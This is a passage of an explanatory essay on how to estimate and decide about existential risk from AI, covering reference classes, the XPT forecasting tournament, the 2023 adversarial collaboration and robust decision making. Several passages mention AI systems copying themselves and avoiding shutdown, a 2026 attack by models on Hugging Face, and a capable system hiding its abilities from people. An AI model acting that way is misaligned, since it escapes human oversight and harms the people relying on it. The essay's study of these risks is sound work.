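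His last point, that a distant danger is less urgent, has held up less well. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys, to 2047. The XPT's superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and one did in 2025. Forecasts that assume slow change have therefore been inaccurate about AI's abilities. They have been more accurate about catastrophes, since none has happened, but forecasters on both sides expected none.

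### Choosing which cases to count

People who start from a base rate still have to decide which cases to count. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* repeats the critics' point that the base rate of human extinction is zero, but treats it as only mildly comforting. The true probability can't be zero, since unprecedented events do happen.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for such cases. It treats every possible rate as equally likely at the start and then takes account of the record:

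chance next time = (times it has happened + 1) / (opportunities + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has survived for about 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/3,002 chance of extinction per century, or about 0.03%. But in nearly all of those centuries people had no technology that could have killed everyone. If we count only the last century, because no earlier one had computers, the rule gives 1/3. If we count only centuries in which people shared the planet with something more intelligent than themselves, there are none, and the rule gives 1/2, which comes entirely from its starting assumption.

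Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) covers several other reference classes. The table shows the chance of extinction within 50 years that each class suggests, as a weighted average and a range.

| Cases counted | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
| Serious incidents with existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
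| Products with serious defects, such as recalled cars | 2.3% | almost 0 to 58.5% |
| Past inventions that people might have feared would end humanity | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Species that met a more capable one | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

How each reference class is defined matters almost as much as which class is chosen. About half of all large animal species died out after humans spread across the world. If humans are the only example of a more capable species, that suggests a base rate of 50%. Averaging over all eight living species of great ape gives about 6%, because Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over some 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

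The figures for inventions have a similar weakness. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on how many inventions one counts. The rule Freitas-Groff uses, which is much like Laplace's, gives a probability of 1/(2n + 2) after n harmless cases. Counting ten broad categories of threatening invention gives 4.5%, while counting 91 separate inventions gives 0.5%.

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species comparison, because so many arguments about AI already rely on it. He gives the second most to known threats, though he expects that class to give too low a figure, because threats such as asteroids have no intent to kill and killing everyone by accident is hard. The average risk of extinction across the classes depends heavily on the method, with an ordinary mean of about 4% and a geometric mean of about 0.03%. The same exercise gives 5% to 60% for the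 share of human resources that AI would come to control, so precedent is much less reassuring about losing power than about extinction.

Every event belongs to many reference classes, and no rule picks out the right one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. An insurer can check whether including a driver's age improves its accident predictions, but nobody can run that check on AI extinction. It has never happened, so the closest class is empty, and the classes with plenty of cases resemble it in different ways. The problem also affects more ordinary forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. A forecaster could have compared a Greek exit with failed negotiations, countries leaving treaties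 or forced changes of currency. They consider AI extinction so much more unusual that no class can justify a probability estimate for use in policy.

Freitas-Groff acknowledges the objection that the two sides will play "reference-class tennis", each answering the other with its preferred comparison. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them at least shows what someone must believe to reach a given figure. On his list, for example, a forecaster who wants to start above 10% has to rely heavily on the effect of humans on other animals.

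Even a large, relevant dataset may not give a useful answer. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a neat mathematical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. But the death tolls in the data are many orders of magnitude below extinction, and a slight downward bend in the curve beyond them would make the answer a thousand times smaller. Natural plagues are easier to forecast because records of them go back centuries. Astral Codex Ten uses these records to put their base rate at about 25% per century.

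### Failed predictions of doom

Another reference class consists of earlier predictions that the world was about to end. The American preacher William Miller convinced thousands of followers that Christ would return by 22 October 1844. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. If someone collected 200 such predictions and all had failed, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1/202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%.

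This calculation is flawed because nobody could ever add a correct prediction of human extinction to the list. Warnings of smaller disasters can be checked fairly, and some of them came true. Engineers warned that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, and epidemiologists warned of a pandemic for years before COVID-19. A list that included these warnings would have a much higher success rate.

People survive false alarms, so they can count how often a frightening argument persuaded many thoughtful people but turned out to be wrong. Failed predictions therefore help estimate the chance of seeing such an argument when there is no danger, which is one of the inputs to Bayes' rule. Paul Ehrlich's failed predictions of mass famine suggest that a scientist's confidence and a large audience are too common among false alarms to be strong evidence of danger. A critic would still have to examine the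 arguments about AI to show that they are as weak as his.

### Whether survival is evidence of safety

A similar problem affects the evidence from 3,000 centuries of human survival. People can only observe a history in which humanity survived, so they would see no past extinction whether the danger had been small or large. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper, and argued that it can make people underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented their own existence.

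If intelligent species on a vast number of planets each faced a 1% chance of extinction per century, only about one in 12 trillion would last 3,000 centuries. The members of a surviving species might conclude from their history that they were safe, although their chance of extinction in the next century would still be 1%.

In a story by the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner survives a volley from a firing squad of fifty marksmen. He could not have observed any other outcome, but he still has good reason to think they meant to miss. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Teruji Thomas, 2024) argues that a species' survival is likewise evidence of low risk, because survival is more likely when the risk is low. Suppose half of all inhabited planets have an extinction risk of 1% per century and the other half 0.01%. About 74% of the species on the safer planets would last 3,000 centuries, but almost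 none on the riskier planets would, so nearly every species that has survived as long as ours would live on a safer planet.

This reply is harder to apply if nobody knows how dangerous the universe is and it is so large that some species would survive either way. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence is then evidence for a safer universe. A long record of survival is still some evidence for one, because in a dangerous universe most observers would belong to much younger species.

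Related species that died out also provide evidence that doesn't depend on human survival, because people can find their remains. The figures that Freitas-Groff takes from Toby Ord imply an extinction risk of about 0.05% per century from the lifespan of the Neanderthals, 0.006% from that of *Homo erectus* and 0.01% from that of a typical mammal species. Laplace's 0.03% falls within this range. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall made a similar comparison in 2019 and concluded that survivorship bias probably hadn't distorted their low estimate of natural risk. They added that there was no such guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced. Observation selection therefore makes little difference to the dispute over AI, because even a perfectly reliable long record would concern volcanoes, asteroids and disease.

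### Allowing for mistakes in the argument

A very low estimate may also be wrong because the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. In 1954 American physicists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to release energy equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT. The test released the equivalent of 15 million tonnes because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react, when in fact it reacted strongly.

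Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out how to allow for such mistakes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the question of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a sceptic's argument gives a 0.12% chance of AI catastrophe and is 95% likely to be sound. If the chance is 10% when the argument is unsound, the total is 0.0012 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00614, or about 0.6%. That is about five times the original figure, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

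The formula also lowers very high estimates. If an argument for a 99% chance of catastrophe is 95% likely to be sound, and the chance is 10% if it isn't, the combined estimate is 94.6%. That makes survival more than five times as likely as the argument alone implies. Few long arguments about the future deserve 95% confidence. With 50% confidence, the combined estimate falls to 54.5%.

When the original estimate is low, the alternative figure largely determines the total. If the sceptic had used 0.1% instead of 10%, the total would have stayed at about 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can supply the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so people have to guess both. The record of false alarms somewhat limits those guesses. Someone who allowed a 5% chance of error and a 10% alternative for each of 200 unrelated doomsday fears would give every one of them at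 least 0.5%, and would expect about one to come true. A sceptic who thinks that is too many can reasonably use a lower alternative for most of the list, but needs a specific reason for either including AI in that group or leaving it out.

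## The case for trusting tested forecasters

Choosing a reference class and weighing a long argument both take judgement, and some people have shown better judgement about the future than others. Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, who help lead the Forecasting Research Institute, want estimates of AI risk to come from people with a tested record of accuracy. They think forecasts improve when organisers choose people for their past accuracy, make them explain their reasoning, confront them with people who disagree, and reward them for doing well.

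In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), Karger, Tetlock and Pavel Atanasov argue that better forecasts could save a huge number of lives, even if the gains are modest and reach only one to five years ahead. In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compared the work to the surveys that have tracked economists' forecasts since the 1960s. He said that politicians already debate AI as if the risk were large enough to matter, but rarely name the number they are starting from.

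### Finding the superforecasters

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Participants forecast, for example, who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether protests would break out in a particular country, and most questions had answers within months. After each year the project named roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. As a group, they stayed well ahead in later years, which would be unlikely if they had reached the top by luck.

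This is good evidence of skill, but only on a narrow range of questions. Karger says most research on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. The encyclopedia entry *Superforecaster* cautions that some writers have exaggerated how far superforecasters outperform experts. The intelligence agencies made little use of the method, partly because officials wanted explanations and were reluctant to act on a probability alone. Karger and Tetlock therefore asked for reasons as well as probabilities when they turned to existential risk.

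### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger and Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic had made people think about global disasters, and many were quoting the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which were one philosopher's opinion. Karger and Tetlock wanted to know what a large group would say if everyone answered the same carefully defined questions.

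The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar gives these two numbers the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions in her own table. The experts included 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
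2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. They then revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined these teams so that superforecasters and experts could try to persuade one another.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions due by 2030 and, for later dates, skill at predicting what other participants would say. They also gave cash prizes to people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence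 of Technological Risk* (2023).

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. For a single danger, the last column gives the median of the experts on that danger.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
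| Extinction from natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% |

The experts and the tested forecasters gave almost the same estimates for natural causes such as asteroids, where scientists can estimate a base rate from millions of years of evidence. There is no such record for AI and nuclear war, and the experts' estimates of extinction from these were seven or eight times as high as the forecasters'. Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts would simply give higher numbers for everything, but they did not.

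However, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore be about how fragile civilisation is, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of that.

The groups disagreed less about the technology itself. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, as defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one in 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. The superforecasters seem to have expected that capable machines would arrive, but that governments and companies would absorb their effects gradually. Still, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among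 efforts to avoid existential risks.

### Few minds changed

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should have let the two groups converge on good predictions, but that they didn't converge. The AI experts' median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, entirely because the experts lowered their forecast, since the superforecasters moved away from them. The experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start.

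Karger puts little weight on even this much convergence. News about AI safety may have reassured the experts during those months, and the change is statistically significant only if one treats the participants' forecasts as independent, which is doubtful because the participants had been talking to one another.

Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. People may do this when the right answer won't be known for decades. The researchers report, in support of this explanation, that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other participants would be.

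The format may also have been at fault. Karger recalls that when an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the exchange made no progress. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, several participants complained about the format, which had them argue in written threads with teammates they knew only by username. One remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply. Another, a superforecaster, recalled that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

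Both groups were also unusual samples. The organisers recruited through blogs, Twitter and organisations that work on existential risk. As a result, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a leading threat. People often join it because they are already worried, so the experts' 3% may be higher than a random sample of AI researchers would have given. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, which makes the experts who stayed even less typical.

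Karger gives reasons why the bias could run the other way. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters also told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters' median may be higher than it would be among superforecasters in general. Nobody knows how large these effects are. The XPT is therefore better evidence that two informed groups can disagree about AI than it is of what either profession as a whole thinks.

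### The debate study of 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute followed up the tournament in 2023 with a debate between sceptics and worried participants, to find out why people disagreed. It was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out where they differ. The 22 participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

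The study counted a collapse of civilisation alongside extinction only if the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion (less than 1% of its present size), for at least a million years, as the journalist Dylan Matthews (2024) explained in Vox. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% over the course of the study, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they heard weren't what had changed their forecasts.

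The institute recruited the worried group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism movement. This would be a serious flaw in a survey of expert opinion, but it matters less here because the institute wanted two groups that strongly disagreed. It does mean that nobody should quote the 20% as the view of experts in general.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* sets out four explanations the institute considered for the disagreement. One was that people hadn't tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other. The evidence is mostly against this. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well. Karger sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. But the worried group began its own summary by saying that survival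 requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. A reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried position left this out. Soares reached his high estimate partly through this reasoning, so the sceptics may have missed something important.

The institute found that differences in what the groups expected to happen by 2030 explained very little of their disagreement. If those differences had explained most of it, a few years of evidence might have settled the matter.

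It found much more support for the idea that they had different expectations about the longer term. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The XPT's forecasts had also drawn closer together at longer range. The AI experts' median for AI extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. In a later survey, whose participants were told to assume AGI by 2070, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 7% and 3%.

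So most of the sceptics weren't assuming that AI would be safe. At a constant level of risk, a 30% chance over a thousand years would mean about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times the sceptics' forecast for extinction or collapse. The sceptics must therefore have expected the harm to come later or to be milder. The two groups may also have had different disasters in mind, since the wider set includes misery short of extinction.

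The evidence also supported the remaining explanation, that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics expected slower change and doubted that arguments with many steps were much use for predicting the future, while the worried group was readier to rely on such arguments. One commenter on the results argued that if a long argument can't persuade careful people with excellent records to put the risk at even 1% or 2%, it probably isn't strong enough to outweigh the poor record of long arguments about the future. That is probably the best reason to side with the superforecasters. It would be more convincing if they had shown that they could tell good arguments about new technology from bad ones, which is a different skill from forecasting elections.

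Such stubbornness isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars with rival theories who worked together. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said that it was complicated. Scholars with rival theories can at least design an experiment to see whose prediction fails, whereas the participants in the AI study had to look for events that might show who was wrong.

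### Measuring a crux

Much of the study therefore went into finding cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds about the larger dispute. The institute asked participants how likely various events were by 2030, and what their forecast of catastrophe would become if each one happened. It then measured each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast, and its value of discrimination, which is how much closer the answer is expected to bring two people's forecasts.

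The notes to the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains the study's data and code, describe an imaginary forecaster, Eve. She gives a 3% chance of AI catastrophe and a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. If the attack happened, her forecast of catastrophe would still be 3%, so the question of whether it will happen has no value of information for her, however alarming the attack might be.

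For most questions the forecast does change, but a consistent forecaster can't expect it to rise or fall on average:

forecast now = P(event) × forecast if it happens + P(no event) × forecast if it doesn't

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. By the formula, their forecast if it didn't happen would be about 0.09%. The average size of the change is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.009, or about 0.018 percentage points. The sceptics would raise their forecast tenfold if this happened, but they think it so unlikely that they expect to learn almost nothing from waiting to find out.

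Suppose such a sceptic is arguing with an invented worried person who thinks the event much more likely.

| Person | Chance of the event | Forecast now | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 40% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.09% |

An onlooker who gives the event a 20% chance, roughly halfway between the two people's estimates, would expect the worried person's forecast to average 0.2 × 28 + 0.8 × 23 = 24%, and the sceptic's to average about 0.27%. The gap would shrink by 1.2 points, from 24.9 to about 23.7. That is about the same as in the study, where one of the top cruxes could be expected to close 1.2 of the 22.7 points between the median pair.

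The gap shrinks in this example because the two people disagree about how likely the event is. If both had given it 20%, the onlooker would have expected no change in either forecast. If the event does happen, the gap grows to 27 points, because the worried person becomes more worried too. The worried person's forecast would then be 28 times the sceptic's, down from 250 times, so the two forecasts would be further apart in points but closer as a ratio.

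The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems reliably do what people intend, but one was a long war between major powers, which might set off a race to build AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, which suggests that each relied partly on the judgement of people it trusted. The institute adds that if any single question could settle a dispute this large, people would probably disagree less already.

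### The cruxes in late 2026

Most of the questions run until 2030, and the war that the worried group asked about has not begun. AI systems have advanced faster than the XPT's superforecasters expected, but few people in the 2023 study would have to change their minds as a result, because they had not found most measures of capability, or AI's near-term economic effects, to be strong cruxes. A sceptic who always expected powerful AI this century, and a slow response to it, can accept AI's gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad without becoming much more afraid of extinction.

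The cruxes about dangerous behaviour have probably moved more. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face was roughly the kind of real event that sceptics had asked to see in place of theoretical arguments, so it should carry some weight with them. But breaking into a company's systems doesn't show that a model can keep itself running and supplied with computing power while people try to shut it down.

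Even a direct test might not settle the question. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong asked whether the METR crux required only that a model start new copies when people turned one off, or something much harder, such as breaking into secure private computing clusters. People who interpret the crux differently could each claim to have been right. Even if everyone agreed that the event had happened, the sceptics would, by their own estimates, raise their probability of catastrophe to only about 1%.

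The sceptics' demand for demonstrations is reasonable if the demonstrations can be safe, because a dangerous ability that shows up in a controlled test gives people time to act. The worried group fears that a sufficiently capable system would hide its abilities until nobody could stop it, in which case no safe demonstration would ever come. But that group also accepted that years of further progress without these abilities would be a reason to worry less, so its members weren't treating a lack of evidence as proof of concealment.

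### Whether either group has the relevant skill

Some critics conclude from so much fruitless discussion that neither group is any good at this kind of forecasting. The two groups' forecasts are so far apart that at least one must be wrong, and both may be. When the Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to several hundred members of the public, their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts. Karger's first reaction was to wonder whether he had learned anything by asking the other two groups. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that participants' accuracy on the XPT questions resolved so far did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk.

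Karger accepts part of this criticism. He warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians. People may be bad at telling a risk of 1% from one in a million, and nobody has found a good way to test them on events that almost never happen, so the true risk could be well below both figures. But if AI is changing so fast that only those working on it can follow, the superforecasters' record may be of little help and the experts' median may be closer to the truth.

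But the criticism goes too far if it treats both groups as guessing at random. The two groups agreed almost perfectly on the risk of natural extinction, which suggests that they can handle tiny probabilities when they have data. There is also some reason to listen to each group on AI. A forecast of extinction from AI depends partly on what AI systems will be able to do, which the experts have studied, and partly on how governments, armies and companies will respond, which is closer to the questions that superforecasters have answered well.

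For people who need a number anyway, Karger recommends trying both the superforecasters' and the experts' figures and seeing whether their decision changes. Clancy did this when weighing the benefits of faster scientific progress against the risk that it would help someone cause a biological catastrophe. He calls the XPT the "gold standard" for estimating that risk, but his results differed greatly depending on which group's forecasts he used. When that happens, Karger says, people should be less sure of their conclusion, whichever group they find more convincing.

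## The case for deciding without an agreed probability

When the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts support different policies, a government still has to choose one. Narayanan and Kapoor think it should choose without looking for a probability that everyone can accept. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object only to using forecasts of human extinction from AI in public policy, and accept that these forecasts may be useful as research or to companies making private decisions.

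### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because other people can ignore them, but people can't opt out of a law. Officials who act on a probability therefore have to explain it to the public, and they can do that only if the forecaster has explained it to them. This matters most when a policy is expensive and some people bear much more of the cost than others. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly would hurt the people and companies who benefit from open models. A government would have to tell them why a speculative danger justifies their loss.

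A forecaster can try to justify a probability by citing past cases, working from a theory, or appealing to personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI. They think the cases people usually cite, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

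A good theory can supply a probability even without past cases. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes can put his chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Outside fiction, forecasts of asteroid impacts come closest to this. Researchers use data from nuclear weapons tests, for example, to help calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests around the world, and a sceptic can check each step. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power an AI system would need to match the human brain, but these estimates rest on much shakier assumptions, and even a correct one wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

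The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons XPT participants gave for their forecasts and found speculation that anyone might offer. For example, an AI system might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident, or it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. The forecasts also varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, at least a hundred times what the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good track record solves the problem, partly because they believe ordinary scoring can't detect people who overestimate very rare events.

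In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) accept much of this diagnosis but want to build the missing theory. They draw on a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors, which broke a disaster down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. This method requires a list of what can go wrong, and nobody has a complete one for AI systems that can attempt almost any task in almost any setting. Rules in the European Union and California already call for assessments of severe AI risks but largely leave the methods undefined. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, along with some ways of losing control of AI. Their models might eventually give citizens risk estimates for those dangers with reasoning they could examine, but a model of human extinction looks much further away.

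### What Narayanan and Kapoor want instead

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to respond faster to new evidence. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they again avoided probabilities. They recommended resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them, as the general approach to catastrophic risks.

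In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They think the speed of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on how fast AI improves. They complain that many AI executives ignore the limits on this change, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI's progress. Another camp, they say, takes these limits seriously but treats existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and use many defences against AI risks, including training AI systems to do what people intend. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central.

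The case for doing without a probability doesn't require doubting that AI will become very capable, but it does depend on a forecast of whether slow institutions will limit how fast AI changes things. If they do, people will have time to see problems and repair their defences. If AI systems can get around them, resilience might fail when people need it most.

### Whether a government can avoid the number

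A reader of the 2024 essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so sure that restrictions would increase a risk nobody can estimate. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a footnote, where they say that people who argue from high estimates have to justify them because they are using them to support limits on freedom. That is a sensible rule about who should argue first, but it doesn't reduce the danger. A government that wrongly allowed a catastrophe would also have failed to protect its citizens' freedom.

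A lack of precedent isn't always a reason for inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. But if astronomers received a credible message that aliens would arrive in 20 years, governments would prepare, even without past cases or a theory of alien behaviour. The comparison supports people worried about AI only if the evidence of danger is as good as that message, and they and their critics disagree about whether it is.

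Another common reply is that a decision implies a probability even if officials refuse to state one. A government that lets companies deploy whatever they like is acting as if the danger were small enough to ignore, and calling a risk "negligible" is a vague estimate. This is mostly right, but a decision usually implies only a broad range of probabilities, and officials may also decide for other reasons, such as respect for rights.

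Forecasters are also easier to hold to account when they state probabilities. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and the invasion began on 24 February. Someone who had called an invasion "possible" could have claimed to be right whatever happened. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way, but Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasting AI milestones, which people can check.

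They also argue that numbers are a poor way to communicate. Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, confused experts when she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. But without the number, nobody would have noticed how differently she and the experts understood optimism.

Another reader pointed out that a forecast of what will happen already includes people's efforts to prevent it, which makes p(doom) look less useful for policy. If astronomers were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. A government needs to know what would happen under each policy it could choose, and it can't learn that from a single p(doom).

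### Robust decision making

Robust decision making starts from the policies. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who gave the definition of deep uncertainty in 2003, helped to develop it at RAND. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, offer it to policymakers who face a future too hard to predict for the usual methods. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that relying on predictions in such cases can undermine public trust. The method has four main steps:

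1. The people involved list the policies they could adopt, what they want to achieve and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to run each policy through many possible futures, often hundreds or thousands.
3. They look for the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. They revise the policies to cope with those conditions, often by adding rules for when to change course, and test them again.

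*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an early use of the method by David Robalino and Lempert, who compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 possible futures. Taxes alone did best when climate damage was low and new technologies spread easily, but the combination was better in most other conditions. People who disagreed about the climate or the economy could see whether their disagreement affected the choice of policy.

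Analysts often compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available one:

regret = cost of the policy in a given future − lowest cost of any policy in that future

Lempert, Popper and Bankes call a policy robust if its regret is small over a wide range of plausible futures. A stricter rule, minimax regret, chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Both rules differ from choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models of climate and the economy, describes that approach as often too conservative.

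### An invented example

Suppose a government has three options, and AI will turn out to be either benign or dangerous. The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Cost if benign | Cost if dangerous | Regret if benign | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 850 | 850 |
| Strict limits now | 100 | 150 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
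| Monitoring, with limits prepared | 20 | 200 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

Minimax regret selects monitoring because it is close to the best policy in both futures, though it is the best in neither. A government that looked only at the worst outcome would choose strict limits, which have the lowest cost in the right-hand future, at 150. It would do so even if it thought the chance of danger was one in a billion.

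To see how much depends on probability, let p be the chance that AI is dangerous. The expected costs are then:

- no safeguards: 1,000p
- strict limits: 100 + 50p
- monitoring: 20 + 180p

Monitoring has a lower expected loss than no safeguards when 20 + 180p is less than 1,000p, which means p is above 20/820, or about 2.4%. It has a lower expected loss than strict limits when p is below 80/130, or about 62%. People who put p at 5%, 20% and 50% could therefore all support monitoring without agreeing on the probability.

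But the lower threshold falls between the sceptics' forecast of 0.12% and the worried group's 20% in the 2023 debate study. At 0.12%, the expected loss is 1.2 with no safeguards and about 20 with monitoring. At 20%, it is 200 with no safeguards and 56 with monitoring. Both groups were forecasting what would happen after people had tried to prevent a catastrophe, so their probabilities of danger without safeguards were presumably higher. The sceptics' probability would have to be about twenty times 0.12% to reach the threshold.

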